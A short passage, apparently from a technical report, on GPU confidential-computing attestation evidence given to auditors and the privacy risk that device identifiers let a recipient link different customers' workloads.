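The draft is in its tenth numbered revision and expires on 25 December 2026 unless renewed. Matching its entries to reference values will require a separate document. Until both are finished, an operator with CC mode off can give auditors the raw evidence and the accompanying archive. Poirier and colleagues warn that such detailed evidence can let a recipient track a workload from one machine to another. Device identifiers would show, for instance, that two jobs for different customers ran on the same GPUs. An operator who wants to avoid this can let an auditor examine the reports on site instead of sending copies.
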